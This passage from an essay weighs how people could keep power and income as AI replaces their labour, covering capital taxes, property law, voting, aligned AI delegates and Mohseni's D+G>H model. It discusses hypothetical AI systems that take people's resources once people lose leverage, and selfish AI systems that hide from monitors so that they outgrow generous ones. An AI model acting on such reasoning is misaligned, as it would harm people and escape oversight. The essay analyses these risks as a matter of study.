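But capital can move. If an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one raises its tax, the investor can put all new investment in the other. The low-tax country would then have twice as much of the investor's capital after roughly a decade if capital earns 5 percent a year, or in less than a year if it earns 100 percent. A country that attracted enough robot factories could soon become too powerful for the others to punish. Trammell and Patel therefore think the tax would need international agreement, which would be hardest to reach when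 it mattered most. Even with an agreement, a family in a country without AI companies would gain only if other countries' taxpayers agreed to share.

Albrecht points out that a tax on capital can hurt workers while their labour still matters. Suppose savers insist on earning 4 percent after tax. If the government takes half of all returns, savers will fund only machines that earn at least 8 percent before tax. Companies then buy fewer machines, each worker produces less, and wages fall. A 10 percent tax would raise the required return only to about 4.4 percent, so a modest tax introduced early would do workers much less harm than a steep one.

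In *Dos Capital*, the blogger thezvi considers unequal wealth a minor problem. He would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. In a world that rich, a very small tax could keep everyone in luxury. But he takes seriously the worry that great wealth turns into political power, and he notes that people without leverage would be receiving charity, whether from a government or a private donor.

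Kulveit and colleagues raise a related problem with relying on the state. A government that taxes wages depends on its citizens for money, but if it taxes AI companies instead and pays everyone an income, the citizens depend on the government. It could then threaten to stop paying people who protested, and they could no longer respond by going on strike.

### Who would enforce people's rights?

The most familiar reply to this concern is that people can keep what they own without being economically useful, as pensioners do. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that people could live on retirement income from their property, as long as people and machines accepted the same law.

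Pensioners are safe partly because other people enforce their rights. Judges and police officers have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. A government that cancelled pensions would also frighten every worker saving for one. If AI systems did the judging and policing, those reasons would disappear, and people's pensions would depend on what the AI systems valued or on who gave them orders. Yudkowsky says that relying on human property law to restrain a superintelligence is like waving a written claim of ownership at the sea.

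Shares in AI companies have the same weakness. A shareholder receives a dividend because a court can order the company to pay it. A small shareholder could do nothing if courts stopped giving such orders or the company became strong enough to ignore them. If AI systems could own property, as Salib and Goldstein propose, they might also outbid human investors for the best investments.

Owners can lose power even when courts protect all their property. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who observes that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position. If an estate keeps all its land and its income stays the same while the economy grows by 3 percent a year, its share of the economy falls by about 95 percent in a century. People could avoid this by owning the fastest-growing assets, if they could buy them.

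Voting might protect them better, because each person has one vote however little they own. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of human-owned company for AI agents, replies to Kulveit and colleagues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives, regulate AI and redistribute income. This is a strong reply for the next few years. Later, its strength would depend on whether the winner of an election could make the police and the army obey. Today a president who lost and refused to leave would need thousands of people to go along with it, but a president with an AI army might need only access to the system that controls it.

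Trammell and Patel answer this problem by arguing that people can have real power either because production needs them or because they can do enough damage. Societies might deliberately preserve people's ability to do damage, much as people who no longer do physical work go to the gym to stay fit. But a capacity for destruction large enough to worry a government with an AI army would be very dangerous in the hands of millions of people. In *Dos Capital*, thezvi endorses Kulveit's objection that people's share of the useful capacity for violence would also fall to zero.

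### Would aligned AI be enough?

AI systems that served people faithfully could defend those who had no leverage of their own. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that such systems could represent people when lawmakers debate matters that people lack the capacity to deal with themselves. Kulveit and colleagues also recommend research on AI delegates that would argue for people's interests. A poor tenant could then have an AI lawyer that read every draft law.

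The behavior of such a system would depend on whom it served. An AI soldier that faithfully obeyed its government would fire on a crowd if ordered to, when a human soldier might refuse, so perfect obedience could leave citizens less safe. Kulveit and colleagues therefore don't think it is enough to make each AI follow its designers' intentions. AI police and judges that were loyal to a constitution, and that no ruler could retrain alone, would be much safer, but somebody would have to build them that way before a ruler came to rely on ones that simply obeyed orders.

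Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, offers a simple test of when law can protect people from an AI that cares nothing for them. Let D be the fraction of its output the AI would lose without people's help. Let G be the damage people and their institutions could do to it if cooperation broke down, as a fraction of what it could produce. Let H be the share of resources people need to live as well as they did before AI. The AI will agree to leave them that much only if

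D + G > H.

Suppose D is 0.2, G is 0.05 and H is 0.1. People are safe, because the AI would lose a quarter of its output by mistreating them and gives up only a tenth of the resources by treating them well. If robots then reduce D to 0.03, and growth in the AI's output reduces G to 0.02, people are no longer safe. Better technology might make them safe again by letting them live as well on less, for example if H fell to 0.04. But once D and G are both zero, the AI gains by taking whatever people have left, however little they need.

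A court's power to punish the AI is part of G, so it protects people only while the punishment is large compared with what the AI can produce. Mohseni accepts that some law might still bind the AI after people had lost all their leverage. Either another AI would then have to enforce that law, or the AI would have to restrain itself. Either way, people's safety would depend on what an AI valued, which is the problem the law was supposed to solve.

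Competition could also weaken the values that protect people. Suppose one group of AI systems leaves 10 percent of its resources to people and another keeps everything. The selfish systems have more to invest, so they grow faster unless someone penalises them. If monitors catch half of them and confiscate 30 percent of what those systems hold, the selfish group loses 15 percent on average. That is more than the 10 percent the generous group gives up, so the generous group grows faster. If the selfish systems learn to hide and monitors catch only a quarter, they lose 7.5 percent on average and grow faster than the generous ones. This assumes that systems multiply according to the resources they keep. Customers and developers might instead choose systems that treat people well, as they do to some extent now.

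### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that stories of gradual decline leave out the people who would object. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe how each loss leads to further losses but neglect the reactions that could slow or reverse the process. People form movements, vote out governments and reject technologies they dislike. They also act on what they expect, as when customers who fear a bank will fail rush to withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. Many people might resist AI long before it made them powerless.

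Kulveit and colleagues do discuss regulation, taxes and international agreements, but Jedlička is right that a long, quiet decline is only one possibility. Industrial workers responded to mechanization by forming unions and winning the vote. But they could also stop the factories by refusing to work, which workers replaced by AI could not do. Resistance would therefore be most likely to succeed while companies and governments still needed many people, and before most people had felt much of the harm. Jedlička also expects resistance to bring serious social conflict, so people might keep more power than Kulveit and colleagues fear but lose some of the peace and growth that the account of gradual decline assumes.

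Even successful resistance might protect only some people. In Mohseni's model, AI has to pay a supplier well only if it can't get what it needs from another. Ten countries that could each supply the same minerals would undercut one another, while a single company that made an essential chip could charge a high price. The company's owners could stay rich and powerful until AI learned to make the chip itself. Everyone else would depend on how those owners chose to treat them.
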